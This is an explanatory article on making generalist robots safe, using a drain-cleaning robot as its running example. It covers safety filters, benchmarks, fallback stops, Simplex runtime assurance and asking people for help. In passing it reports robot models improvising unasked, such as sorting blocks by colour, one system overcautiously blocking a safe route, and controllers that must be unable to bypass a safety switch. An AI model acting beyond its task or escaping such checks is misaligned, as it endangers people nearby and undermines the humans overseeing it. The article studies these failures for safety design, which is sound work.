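A clip proves that a robot did something at least once. If the robot removed the paper in only one attempt in 20, a company that filmed 60 attempts would still have a 95% chance of getting at least one success on film.

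Generalist reports that improvisation gets stronger with fewer training steps, presumably because the model stays closer to its broad pretraining. A maker of drain robots may therefore have to give up some improvisation to make the robot reliable at its ordinary job. Improvisation can also be unwelcome. Some models trained only to put one block in one bowl began sorting blocks by colour. That is harmless with toys, but similar improvisation in a plant room might cause harm.

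### A caretaker shows the robot once

Suppose the caretaker finds the drain robot waiting beside a puddle with its jet off. She picks up a pair of handheld grippers, lifts the grate, pulls out the cloth and drops it in a bucket. Lifting the grate and pulling out the cloth would fit into a model like GEN-1.5 as two recordings of, say, ten seconds each, with ten seconds left for what the robot is sensing.

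If the robot managed each part 59% of the time, it would manage both about 35% of the time (0.59 × 0.59). At 83%, it would manage both about 69% of the time, but to get there the caretaker would have to stuff the cloth back and pull it out dozens of times. Handling a wet cloth is probably harder than most of Generalist's tasks, so both figures may be too high.

The robot also has to infer several things that the recording doesn't state:

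- **The goal.** She wanted the water to drain. The recording would look the same if she had wanted the cloth back.
- **Which details matter.** The jet has to be off before anyone lifts the grate, but it doesn't matter which side the bucket is on.
- **How hard to pull.** Without a force sensor in the grippers, the robot needs the gentle probing and the force limit from earlier.
- **What she checked.** She may have looked round for people before opening a hole in the floor, and the recording doesn't show why she turned her head.
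- **When to do it.** She lifted the grate because the jet hadn't lowered the water, and the jet ran before the recording began.

The last of these is where a wrong lesson is most likely. At least four rules fit what she did. The table shows what each would make the robot do in four situations, and the demonstration belongs in the third column:

| Rule | Drain is dry | Grease, and the jet lowers the water | Water stays, cloth visible | Water stays, cloth hidden |
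|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always lift the grate | Lift | Lift | Lift | Lift |
| Lift it if water is standing | Leave | Lift | Lift | Lift |
| Lift it if the jet doesn't lower the water | Leave | Leave | Lift | Lift |
| Lift it if a cloth is visible | Leave | Leave | Lift | Leave |

Repeating the same demonstration 50 times would improve the robot's grip but wouldn't rule out any of these rules. Three different recordings would rule out all but the third. If the caretaker leaves the grate alone at a dry drain, the first rule is wrong. If she leaves it alone while the jet clears some grease, the second is wrong. If she lifts it when she can't see a cloth, the fourth is wrong. Two of these recordings show her not lifting the grate, which few people would think to record.

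A model like GEN-1.5 attempts whatever task is in its input, and the recording alone doesn't specify when to lift a grate. It would be safer to store the recording as a skill that the planner loads only after the water check has failed. Operators can also withdraw a lesson stored this way by deleting the recording. Training changes the network itself, which makes a wrong lesson harder to find and remove. Even a small change in the weights can make a large difference to behaviour. Ten training steps change GEN-1.5's weights by less than 0.15%, but they raised its success rate from 59% to 83%.

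### Checking the fix before other robots get it

A wrong lesson in one robot might open ten grates a day for no reason. In a fleet of 100 robots it would open 1,000, and at three minutes each that would take 50 hours of robot time a day. The operator could check the lesson in stages:

1. **Write it down.** An engineer states the lesson as a condition, a series of actions and an expected result, so that a person can disagree with it.
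2. **Replay old jobs.** A program applies the condition to stored water-level readings and counts how often the robot would have lifted the grate. If one job in 200 brings an unlisted situation, 1,000 jobs should produce about five lifts. If the program counts 300, the condition is wrong. This costs almost nothing, but it can't show whether lifting the grate would have helped.
3. **Set up test drains.** One robot tries all four situations in the table, and then other grates and other blockages. It passes if the water falls afterwards, the cloth is in the bucket and the grate is back in place. At a dry or greasy drain, it passes by leaving the grate alone.
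4. **Repeat the ordinary work.** If engineers retrained the controller, as Recova does with people's corrections, the robot should also wash normal drains again, in case the new training made it worse at that.
5. **Start with a few robots.** At first a caretaker approves each lift after looking at the camera picture.

The operator should also share the condition for using a fix separately from the movement that carries it out. "Lift the grate if the jet doesn't lower the water" makes sense for any robot in the fleet that can lift a grate. But the movement may work only for robots with the same gripper in buildings with the same kind of grate, so a robot with wider jaws would need its own demonstration.

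## Checking an improvised action for side effects

The drain script can flood a floor, but it never lifts the grate. A robot that is free to lift it can leave an open drain that somebody could step into. The object underneath may also not be a cloth but part of a valve that keeps sewage from flowing back, broken glass, or a live cable, and the script would never have pulled on any of these.

Some models also improvise when nobody needs them to, as GEN-1.5 did when it sorted blocks by colour. A robot therefore needs to check a new action for side effects before carrying it out.

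### The lamp, the cord and the pitcher

In an October 2026 position paper, Tsai and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, imagine a household robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. The planned path passes a collision check because it keeps the arm well clear of the pitcher, but when the robot moves the lamp, the cord pulls the pitcher off the table.

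A collision check compares the shape of the arm and its load with the shapes around them, so it cannot detect which objects are tied together or leaning on each other. The cloth in the drain, for example, could be wound round the float of a valve, and pulling it out would then break the valve.

The robot can fail here in two ways, which need different fixes. It may not detect the cord, or it may detect the cord and still pull, because it predicted the effect badly or didn't use the prediction to limit its movement. If the camera can't show whether the cord passes through the handle, Tsai and colleagues want the robot to look from another angle or ask the user. The robot should treat a fact it can't establish as unknown rather than assume the action is safe.

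They also propose a simple test that changes only the route of the cord and keeps the request and the positions of the lamp and pitcher the same. A robot that moves the lamp in exactly the same way both times has ignored the cord.

### Do the rules still fit the scene?

Tsai and colleagues use the term "protection validity" for whether the constraints a robot is enforcing still express the safety requirement, given the current scene and its history. (A robot also needs a safe way to stop, which the next section covers.)

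Suppose the robot must make sure nobody gets hurt at the drain. During washing, it does this by limiting the jet pressure and stopping if anyone comes within a metre. Once the grate is off, the robot can follow both rules and still drive away, leaving the hole open. It then also needs a rule to stay beside the drain until the grate is back on.

That rule has to outlast the task, because the hole stays open even if somebody sends the robot to another room. Tsai and colleagues would keep such a restriction in force until the robot has evidence about the object itself. In the drain example, that means a new picture of the grate in its frame, not just a log entry.

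The researchers also ask who may change a rule. A homeowner's ban on entering a room and a guest's request to fetch something from it both reach the robot as language. Writing the ban at the top of the prompt is not enough, because current vision-language-action models don't generally prioritize that text over later requests. The researchers suggest separate inputs for rules and tasks, and a check outside the model on who may change the rules.

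The paper contains thought experiments and no results. Other groups have built and tested parts of what it asks for.

### Rules written and judged by language models

People can't write down every common-sense rule for a robot, so Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, had AI models write them. The work, from Google DeepMind, is known as ASIMOV. One version of the process has four steps:

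1. The program takes an ordinary picture of a home or office.
2. A vision-language model suggests a dangerous addition, such as a small child next to the robot, and an image generator adds it.
3. The vision-language model writes good and bad instructions for the new scene, and a rule against the bad ones.
4. The program collects the rules into a "constitution", which becomes part of the prompt of a model that judges each instruction before the robot acts.

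Further cases came from hospital injury reports. Judgements made with the best set of generated rules matched people's in 84.3% of cases, a higher rate than with rules written by hand. Automatic revision raised one set's agreement with people from 68.7% to 80.6%.

A check on instructions can also approve an action whose danger appears only later. "Lift the grate" is a reasonable instruction, but following it leaves an open hole. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) argues that guardrails that block explicit hazards struggle when the instruction is harmless and the risk comes from changes in the scene.

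*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents the second version of the benchmark, which measured this weakness by giving models short descriptions of real accidents. The three largest models identified the likely type of injury 92.3% of the time on average. Scores were lower on two judgements that an improvising robot depends on. The top score was 74% for judging how a proposed action would change the risk, and 66% for judging how severe the most likely injury would be afterwards.

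Models did worse still when they had to apply a robot's physical limits to a picture. They broke the stated limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases. In one example, the robot had a simple clamp and could not lift anything whose off-centre weight would make it swing round. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all chose unsafe places to grip. A drain grate held by one corner would swing in the same way.

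Those models are more than a year old, and newer ones are probably better. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 stopped a humanoid when a person came near and resumed only when the area was clear. The newest version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests a planner that directs other programs. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, writes that it measures whether the planner refuses unsafe calls to those programs, predicts whether a task is possible, and requests human help when it is uncertain. *ARC* (2026) points out that the benchmark doesn't certify a whole robot or settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site. A planner could score well without being given the rule that forbids opening drains in this plant room during working hours.

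### A cup of water and a dry sponge

A safety filter sits between the controller and the motors and blocks or alters commands that would break a safety limit. Most filters enforce geometric limits, such as a minimum distance from a table. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a filter whose limits also depend on what the robot is holding.

The robot first maps the objects in the scene from 50 to 200 images. For each object, a language model then answers questions about what the robot is carrying. If the robot is holding a cup of water, it must keep the cup upright, approach a laptop slowly, and not move the cup over it. None of these limits applies to a dry sponge.

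The filter turns each forbidden region into a number *h*, which is positive outside the region and zero at its edge. It then changes the commanded movement as little as possible while keeping

rate of change of *h* ≥ −*α*(*h*)

where *α* is a function that shrinks to zero at the edge. Suppose *h* is the distance in metres and *α*(*h*) = 0.25*h* per second. Two metres from the edge, the robot may approach at 0.5 metres per second, and at 20 centimetres only at 5 centimetres per second. It slows down so much that it never crosses. A smaller *α* makes the robot more cautious.

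The researchers steered a real robot arm through 40 movements with each type of filter. When the arm carried a cup of water near some books, it broke a limit 70% of the time without a filter and 65% of the time with a purely geometric one. With the semantic filter, it broke no limits in this scene or any of the others. In a kitchen, the semantic filter also stopped a trained controller from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a spray can on a stove.

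However, zero violations means only that the arm obeyed its limits, many of which the language model had chosen. On a separate set of more than 50 constraints, the model found 99% of the correct ones, but only 60% of the constraints it produced were correct, so many of them prohibited something harmless.

The filter also treats every object as stationary unless the robot moves it, and its semantic limits apply only to the gripper and whatever it holds. In the lamp example, the filter could keep the lamp away from the pitcher but would not limit how the robot pulls the cord. At the drain, the robot would first have to identify what it had just gripped under dirty water before the filter could apply the right limits.

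### Boundaries drawn from camera images

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE, a system designed to let a mobile robot work out where it can safely go in a place it has no map of. A vision-language model uses the camera image to write rules with four spatial terms: on, near, around and between. For example, a wet-floor sign makes the area around it unsafe, and a row of traffic cones closes the space between them. A second program finds those objects in the image and marks the unsafe areas on a floor grid, and a filter of the kind described above keeps the robot out of them.

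In 60 simulated trials, half of them with a goal that would lead the robot somewhere unsafe, CORE behaved correctly 95% of the time. A filter that only avoided obstacles prevented none of the unsafe trips. One that used rules a language model had written before the robot set off prevented about 17%, which suggests that general rules help little unless they are adapted to the scene.

On a real four-legged Spot robot, CORE succeeded in 26 of 30 trials. In one failure, the model was too cautious and blocked a safe route. The other three came from putting a boundary in the wrong place or failing to recognise an object. The filter enforced every boundary it had.

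The model needs about four seconds to produce its rules, and a robot moving at half a metre per second covers two metres in that time. CORE also has to identify a dangerous area before the robot enters it. The researchers calculated that at least 90% of trips would be safe if the area within four metres of the robot is clear at the start and the estimate of how often the model detects hazards is accurate. For a robot that makes 20 trips a day, that would still allow two unsafe trips a day.

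CORE could keep a second robot away from the open drain, particularly if somebody put cones around it. But its rules only cover where the robot may go. They can't express "don't pull this", so CORE would miss the cable and the cord.

### Deciding what the arm may touch

A robot that avoids all contact can't reach far into a full cupboard or a drain. In *IMPACT*, Ling, Owalekar and colleagues (2025) used a vision-language model to rate objects from 0 to 10, with higher scores for those that would tolerate contact less well. In one scene, a toy bear scored 3 and a wine glass scored 8.

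The rating alone isn't enough, because a harmless object can knock over a fragile one. In Bovitz (2026), *New AI Lets Robots Decide Which Collisions Are Safe*, an article from the University of Southern California, Owalekar explains that a plastic bottle beside a glass one is as risky to hit as the glass. IMPACT therefore imagines many slightly different pushes at each point on a low-rated object and checks where the object would end up. It combines the results into a safety score *f* between 0 and 1, and calculates

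new cost = *w* × rating + (1 − *w*) × (10 − 10*f*)

With a weight *w* of 0.5, chosen here for illustration, pushing a toy rated 3 has a penalty of 2 if the push is towards empty space (*f* = 0.9) and 6 if it is towards a glass (*f* = 0.1). A path planner then looks for the route to the target with the lowest total penalty.

In simulation, IMPACT succeeded in 73.75% of trials, compared with 15.75% for the same planner when it had to avoid all contact. Most of this gain came from simply allowing contact. With every object rated 0, the planner still succeeded in 65% of trials, so the model's judgement of which objects are fragile added about nine percentage points.

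The success rate on a real arm was 61%. Some attempts failed because part of the robot got stuck on an object or the gripper hit something while turning. Others failed because the model's ratings differed from what people would accept. An attempt could also count as a success if the robot moved the most fragile objects by up to 10 centimetres, far enough to push a glass off the edge of a table.

IMPACT plans once and then moves without further feedback, so it can't react if an object starts to tip. It also needs a fairly complete view of the scene, and under a grate most of the scene is hidden. It predicts pushes between separate objects, but not what happens when a cord connects them.

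### Should the robot be narrow or general?

None of these methods catches everything, which is an argument for not letting a robot improvise at all. An engineer can test the drain script at each of its four pressures, with and without standing water, but a planner that chooses among ten actions can produce a million different six-step plans. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) want robots that do far more than follow scripts. They acknowledge that established methods give strong assurances for physical limits such as avoiding collisions, but consider it infeasible to list all the common-sense limits.

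On this view, people should adapt the building to the robot. A strainer basket under the grate would catch the cloth, and a cleaner could empty it once a week. Warehouse operators already adapt their buildings for picking robots. Developers of general models also admit their models' limits. Google DeepMind (2026) lists a limited ability to generalise to unfamiliar tasks as a known limitation of the robot model it designed to run offline.

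The opposing argument is that nobody will rebuild a home to suit a robot, so a robot that doesn't understand its surroundings is more dangerous there than one that does. Alexander Robey, quoted in Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), says that shutting down at predefined limits was often enough when designers could anticipate most risks. His co-author George Pappas gives the example that pouring hot water into a mug is fine, but pouring it onto a hand is harmful. The movement can be identical in both cases, so a limit on movement alone won't distinguish them.

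The tests of CORE and the semantic filter support this argument, since purely geometric checks let the robot enter closed areas and hold water over books. The researchers chose those scenes because avoiding obstacles would not be enough in them, so the tests show that such dangers exist but not how often a robot would meet them.

The disagreement depends largely on how often improvising does harm. Suppose five of 1,000 drain jobs bring an unlisted situation, and the robot does harm in all five if it continues its script. As in the earlier example, an alarm catches 90% of unlisted situations and also goes off in 5% of normal jobs, so it sounds about 54 times. Suppose also that when a planner improvises, it does harm in 1% of jobs.

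| Design | Harmful jobs per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Script alone | 5 |
| Script that stops at an alarm and calls a person | 0.5 |
| Script, with a planner that improvises after an alarm | About 1 |
| Planner that improvises on every job | 10 |

The safest design is a narrow robot that gives up easily, but it needs 54 visits from a person. That is acceptable in a building with a cleaner on duty, but much less acceptable in the home of someone who bought the robot because they can't bend down. The planner could avoid many of those visits but would be slightly less safe.

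This depends heavily on the invented 1% rate of harm from improvising. If the rate were 10%, using the planner after alarms would result in about six harmful jobs, more than using the script alone. The two approaches would result in the same number at a rate of about 8%. Failure rates in the real-robot tests above were higher, at 13% for CORE and 39% for IMPACT, although many of those failures would have harmed nobody.

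### A general planner above fixed limits

Many developers combine the two approaches. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* recommends using a reasoning model to judge what is safe in context, and hardware-specific low-level controllers to prevent collisions and regulate force. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier.

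At the drain, the planner could choose to pull out the cloth, but a fixed rule capped the pull at 10 newtons. The cap would hold even if the planner made a mistake, so nobody has to verify the planner to be sure of the cap.

A cap on force or speed works only if it suits the object. Ten newtons is reasonable for a cloth, but it could drive a shard of glass through a hose, and any contact with a live cable may be too much. A speed that is safe with an empty gripper can throw dirty water out of a full bucket. *Initiation Safety* (2026) observes that makers of fixed-task robots calibrate collision and force limits once, at installation. A general robot's load, its task and the people around it change all day.

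Letting the planner set the limits would solve this, but the limits would then no longer protect against the planner's mistakes. A compromise is to let the planner tighten the limits but never loosen them. If it recognises glass, it can lower the force limit or forbid the pull, and if it mistakes glass for cloth, the ordinary limit still applies. That ordinary limit must be low enough to be safe for objects the planner fails to recognise, so the robot will fail to free some cloths that need a stronger pull.

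Sinha and colleagues warn that combining two layers can also cause unsafe behaviour that neither would produce alone, if their timing or representations of the scene do not match. For example, if the planner uses an outdated image to approve lifting the grate, the controller can obey every force limit even though somebody is now standing on it.

Some hazards are invisible to both layers. A camera can't tell a live cable from a dead one, so the robot needs a fixed rule against gripping any cable, however high the planner's confidence is.

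### Lifting the grate one step at a time

A robot can reduce its dependence on predictions by doing less between observations. The system in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) lets the model issue one command at a time and observe the result before choosing the next, because the consequences of physical actions are hard to predict. *From bits to atoms* (2026) similarly notes that even a single action can immediately change the risks in a scene. For the drain robot, the sequence might be:

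1. Take a new picture. Check that nobody is near the grate and that no hose or cord runs through it.
2. Lift the grate, put it down where nobody will trip over it, and record that the drain is open.
3. Look at the object before touching it. If it is a cable, glass, fixed to the pipe or impossible to identify, leave it and call a person.
4. Pull gently, as in the earlier probe, and compare pictures. If anything other than the object has moved, stop.
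5. Put the grate back, and clear the record only when a new picture shows it in its frame.

The comparison in step 4 does not require a list of hazards. In the lamp example, it would show that the pitcher had moved a few millimetres, even if the robot had never noticed the cord. It works only for harm that builds up gradually and in view of the camera, so it would come too late for a cracked pipe that breaks at the first pull.

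## Stopping safely and asking for help

Sometimes a robot has to stop before it finishes a task. The drain robot may find a cable under the grate, or a cloth that doesn't come loose when pulled with 10 newtons of force. By then there is water on the floor, the hose is under pressure, and the grate is lying beside an open hole. If the robot only switches itself off, all three hazards remain.

Tsai and colleagues use the term "safe non-completion" for a task that fails without harming anyone or anything. They point out that refusing a task isn't enough if the robot is already moving or holding something. The robot needs a fallback, and the right one depends on what it is doing and what has broken.

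### Five kinds of fallback

| Fallback | What happens | Where it suits | How it can do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting power | The motors go dead, and brakes (if fitted) lock the joints | An arm with brakes and an empty gripper | A humanoid falls over, or a gripper drops its load |
| Controlled stop | The motors slow the robot down, then the power goes off | Most moving robots | The robot travels further, and a faulty controller may not brake at all |
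| Holding position | The robot stops but keeps its motors on | A robot that has to balance or hold up a load | The battery runs down, or an arm keeps pressing on somebody it has trapped |
| Putting down the load | The robot finds a free surface and lets go | A pot of soup or a full bucket | The surface is unstable or within a child's reach |
| Retreating | The robot moves out of the way | A blocked corridor | The robot moves while its information is unreliable, as the Cruise taxi did when it pulled over |

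A robot can combine several safe actions. One carrying soup might slow down, put the pot on a table and then back away. If its camera fails, it can still hold the pot, but it shouldn't drive anywhere.

A robot can hold its position only while it has enough charge left to move somewhere safe. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that idling Waymo taxis ran out of charge during holiday gridlock in July 2026 and blocked traffic for hours. Suppose a robot has 400 watt-hours left, uses 100 watts while it waits and needs 50 watt-hours to reach a side room. It has to leave after three and a half hours, even if no one has answered its call.

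### A fallback for the drain

For the drain robot, a designer could write the fallback as a fixed sequence:

1. **Close the water supply** and stop the pump, so that no more water reaches the floor.
2. **Release the pressure** left in the hose, through a valve that leads back to the tank. Otherwise the hose could spray or whip when a cleaner disconnects it.
3. **Make the hole safe.** Put the grate back if its frame is clear. If not, stay beside the hole.
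4. **Mark the wet floor** with a warning light and a sign at the edge of the puddle.
5. **Report** what happened, with a picture, the water-level readings and a list of anything left open or unfinished.

The most urgent steps come first, in case the robot breaks down halfway. The first two need no camera, network or language model. They can even work without electricity if one spring closes the supply valve to stop the water and another opens the pressure valve when the power fails or is cut.

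The robot should keep measuring the water after closing the valve. If the level is still rising, the water is coming from somewhere else, perhaps a full main sewer. The robot can't stop that, but it can change its request for help from routine to urgent.

### Stopping without spilling

A robot arm that brakes hard to avoid hitting someone can still scald them with the coffee it is carrying. Hynninen and Kyrki (2026) measured this trade-off in *Emergency Stopping for Liquid-manipulating Robots*. They had a real robot arm carry an open cylinder, 80 millimetres wide and filled with water to a height of 100 millimetres, and triggered an emergency stop when the arm was moving at about half a metre per second.

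| Method | Stopping time | Largest tilt of the water |
|---|---|---|
| Brake quickly, ignoring the liquid | 0.73 seconds | 22.3 degrees (spilled) |
| Brake quickly, but limit the tilt to 5 degrees | 0.87 seconds | 5.3 degrees |

Both methods avoided sudden changes in acceleration, so smooth braking alone didn't prevent the spill. The water rises at the wall of the cylinder by the radius times the tangent of the tilt, which is 40 × tan 22.3° ≈ 16 millimetres with the first method and about 4 with the second. A cup with a centimetre of free space below the rim would have spilled only with the first method.

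The slower method treats the water as a pendulum. For a cylinder of radius *R* filled to height *h*, the pendulum's length is

*l* = *R* / (1.84 × tanh(1.84*h*/*R*))

This gives a length of about 22 millimetres for the test cylinder, where the water sloshes around 3.4 times a second. In a bucket 30 centimetres wide with 20 centimetres of dirty water, the length is about 83 millimetres and the water sloshes 1.7 times a second, so the robot needs to brake differently for each container. Twenty times a second, the program recalculates the quickest stop that won't spill the water, so a plan is always ready when an alarm comes.

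The researchers also gave the program wrong pendulum lengths. When the length was 50% too long, the water tilted by 8.1 degrees. When it was 50% too short, the tilt was only 1.8 degrees, but the stop took 0.99 seconds. So a robot that can't measure its container might do better to assume a short pendulum, although errors in either direction were about equally bad in simulation.

These results come from one arm movement and one simple container. The method also assumes that the arm can move in any direction while braking, which it can't do if a wall or a person is on one side. The gentler stop takes 0.14 seconds longer, and Tsai and colleagues note that it can prevent both the collision and the spill only if it starts earlier.

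### Keeping a safe stop within reach

Runtime assurance is a way to make sure the robot starts its fallback in time. A common version, the Simplex design, has three parts. An advanced controller does the robot's normal work but is too complicated to verify. A trusted controller, which engineers have checked thoroughly, does only a few simple things, such as braking or closing a valve. A switch selects which of the two is in control.

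At each check, the switch calculates what would happen if the advanced controller stayed in charge until the next check. If the trusted controller might then be unable to reach a safe state, the switch gives it control immediately.

In the drain example, the corridor floods once the water has risen 20 millimetres, and with the drain blocked it rises half a millimetre per second. Suppose the switch checks every 2 seconds, the valve takes 4 seconds to close, and the sensor may be wrong by 2 millimetres. The trusted controller has to take over at

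20 − 2 − 0.5 × (2 + 4) = 15 millimetres

The water reaches that level after 30 seconds. The check at 10 seconds should have stopped the jet well before then, but the switch still works if a planner tries the jet once more. The calculation depends only on the water and the valve, so nobody has to predict what the planner will do.

If the valve sticks, the robot cannot reach a safe state at any water level, so it should test the valve before each job.

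A change of load can also make the calculation wrong. A robot moving at speed *v* needs a stopping distance of *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*), where *t* is its reaction time and *a* its braking rate. At 1 metre per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 1 metre per second squared, it needs 0.7 metres. If a full bucket halves the safe braking rate, the robot needs 1.2 metres. Suppose the switch still uses the old figure when somebody steps out a metre ahead. The robot must then either brake hard and spill water on the person or brake gently and run into them. Slowing to 0.7 metres per second as soon as it picks up the bucket would cut the stopping distance to about 0.63 metres, so it could stop in time without spilling the water.

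Tsai and colleagues use "protection viability" to mean that a robot still has a way to satisfy its safety rules (protection validity, from the previous section, concerns whether they are the right rules). For methods like Simplex, they add two conditions: the advanced controller must be unable to bypass the switch, and the robot must still have enough information, time and control to act. The second condition is harder for humanoids to meet, because a robot in mid-stride may fall if it freezes. Tsai and colleagues mention learned monitors that address whether a humanoid can stop safely.

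### Planning for failures that give no warning

Some failures leave no time for a fallback. If a gripper suddenly loses its grip, the load falls from wherever the robot is holding it. *Failing Gracefully* (Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes assuming that a failure will happen and choosing movements that would make it less harmful. For example, a robot carrying hot water down a hallway can hold the bottle on the side away from a person.

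Their planner looks for the path with the lowest value of

movement cost + *w* × (sum of likelihood × severity)

The likelihood is the chance of harming a particular person or object if a failure occurs at that moment. Severity is a number for how bad that harm would be, and *w* sets how much weight the planner gives to avoiding harm relative to keeping the path short. The sum covers the robot's body, whatever it is carrying and, if that is a container, its contents.

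To test such plans, the researchers built a simulator called FailBench, which has no connection to the earlier benchmark of the same name for judging robot videos. It can stop a motor, loosen a joint, add noise to a sensor, weaken a grip or cut the power. The published test used only dropped objects. A simulated arm carried an object across a table along one of four paths, and engineers had assigned a severity of 10 to some of the things below and 2 to the others. Each path had 60 runs, with a 25% chance of a drop at a random moment:

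| Path | Movement cost | Predicted harm | Total with *w* = 1 | Average harm in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.567 | 0.347 | 1.914 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.280 | 0.430 | 1.710 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 1.359 | 0.363 | 1.722 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.958 | 0.236 | 2.194 | 0.27 |

The formula would select path 2, which did the most harm in simulation. Path 3's total is almost the same, but it did one-fourteenth as much harm. The prediction was right about which paths were safest and most harmful, but it rated path 1 as slightly safer than path 3, when path 1 did about eight times as much harm.

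The choice also depends on *w*, which has no obviously correct value. The planner would choose path 2 if *w* is below about 1.2, path 3 if it is between about 1.2 and 4.7, and path 4 if it is higher.

Part of the error probably arises because the program estimates likelihood from how much two objects overlap when seen from above, which ignores rolling and bouncing. Chance may also contribute, since a 25% failure rate gives only about 15 drops per path. The general idea still seems sound, and a simple version needs no formula. For example, the drain robot can carry the grate a few centimetres above the floor instead of at waist height, and keep it away from people's feet.

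### Deciding when to ask

A robot can ask a person what to do after it has stopped safely, or before it acts if it is unsure. Language models alone are poor at judging when the robot should ask, because they can assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

In 2023, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, presented an influential solution called KnowNo. It uses conformal prediction, the method that set the alarm thresholds earlier, to decide which of the robot's options are still plausible:

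1. A language model writes up to four possible next actions. The program adds a fifth option, that the right action isn't listed.
2. The model gives each option a confidence between 0 and 1.
3. The program keeps every option whose confidence is above a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

The threshold comes from practice cases in which people have marked the correct action. For each case, the program calculates a score equal to 1 minus the model's confidence in that action. With 99 cases and an acceptable error rate of 15%, it sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 85th, since (99 + 1) × 0.85 = 85. If that score is 0.80, the threshold is 1 − 0.80 = 0.20.

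Now suppose the drain robot has lifted the grate, and the camera shows something grey under the water. The model might give these confidences:

| Option | Unclear picture | Clear picture of a cloth |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the object out | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| Leave it and call a plumber | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Take another picture | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Put the grate back and run the jet | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Something else | 0.04 | 0.02 |

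With the unclear picture, two options are above 0.20, so the robot asks whether to pull or call a plumber. With the clear picture, only pulling is above 0.20, so the robot pulls without asking. A stricter limit on errors lowers this threshold, so more options exceed it and the robot asks more often.

For tasks with several steps, the program scores each practice case by the lowest confidence the model assigned to the correct action at any step. The error limit then applies to the whole task, not to each step separately.

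Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a real robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, though the model had been told only some of them. KnowNo completed 74% of 50 trials, against a target of 75%, while a robot that never asked for help completed 38%. But KnowNo asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. A simpler method, which kept adding options until their combined confidence passed a threshold, did about as well but asked at 72% of steps.

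Those questions were hard to avoid because the robot had no other way to learn the missing preferences. With a weaker model, the robot asks even more often. In a kitchen task with GPT-3.5, which favoured the options labelled D and E, the method still reached its target for correct plans, but the robot asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% with the model used in the main tests.

The error limit holds only if the person answers correctly, the text given to the model describes the relevant objects, and the arm can carry out the chosen action. Like the alarm thresholds, it also requires new cases to resemble the practice cases. If no practice case involved a live cable, the model could assign a high probability to a cable being a cloth, and the robot would pull it without asking. The option "something else" helps only if the model assigns it a high enough probability.

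Later systems use other triggers. Recova asks for help after its own repair has failed. This reduces the number of questions, but it is acceptable only if a failed repair does no damage. A failed attempt to free a ring stuck on a peg is harmless, but a failed repair can damage a cable. A robot could also ask for help when its diagnosis ends without identifying a cause.

A robot that asks a question needs a rule for what to do if nobody answers. The drain robot can send the picture, ask "Pull this out or call a plumber?" and keep the water supply closed until it gets a reply.

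### Advice, control and privacy

The person who answers may be thousands of kilometres away. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes staff who answer questions from the company's taxis but don't drive them. The taxi can accept or reject their advice. A signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a taxi and a centre in the United States, and 250 milliseconds if the centre is abroad.

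A delay of 250 milliseconds each way is harmless when the operator answers a question like "pull or call a plumber?", but it matters when the operator steers. The robot then responds to an event at least half a second late, plus the operator's reaction time. In half a second, an arm moving at 10 centimetres per second travels 5 centimetres. The robot itself must therefore enforce the force limit for pulling the cloth.

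Home robots often need a person to take control, not just give advice. When 1X opened orders for its humanoid NEO in October 2025, it planned to let owners book a session with an employee for chores the robot hadn't learned. The employee would steer NEO while looking through its cameras. This lets the robot do chores its own controller can't yet handle, and recordings of the sessions can help train that controller.

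Remote help lets a stranger see inside the home, including medicines, letters and whoever walks past. 1X said owners would approve each session and could blur people in the picture and mark areas as off limits. These protections help, but blurring can hide what the operator needs to see, such as a child holding the object the robot is about to grasp.

A robot usually exposes less private information by asking for advice than by handing over control. The drain robot can send one picture cropped to the grate, along with its water readings. It needs to send live video only if somebody has to steer the arm, and video of a plant room would show fewer private things than video of a bedroom.

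### When every taxi asked at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's taxis normally treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

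Waymo's robotaxis coped fairly well at the start of San Francisco's December power cut. The Voice of San Francisco reports that a Waymo director told a city hearing in March 2026 that the trouble grew as the cut continued into the evening. *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Waymo's data showed nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* describes 63 reported cases of cars stopping in intersections, some of them allegedly blocking emergency vehicles.

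A backup can fail at the same time as the main system if both rely on the same staff. Police and firefighters could call Waymo on a backup telephone line, but the surge in requests from the cars also delayed answers on that line, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes in at least one case (KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*).

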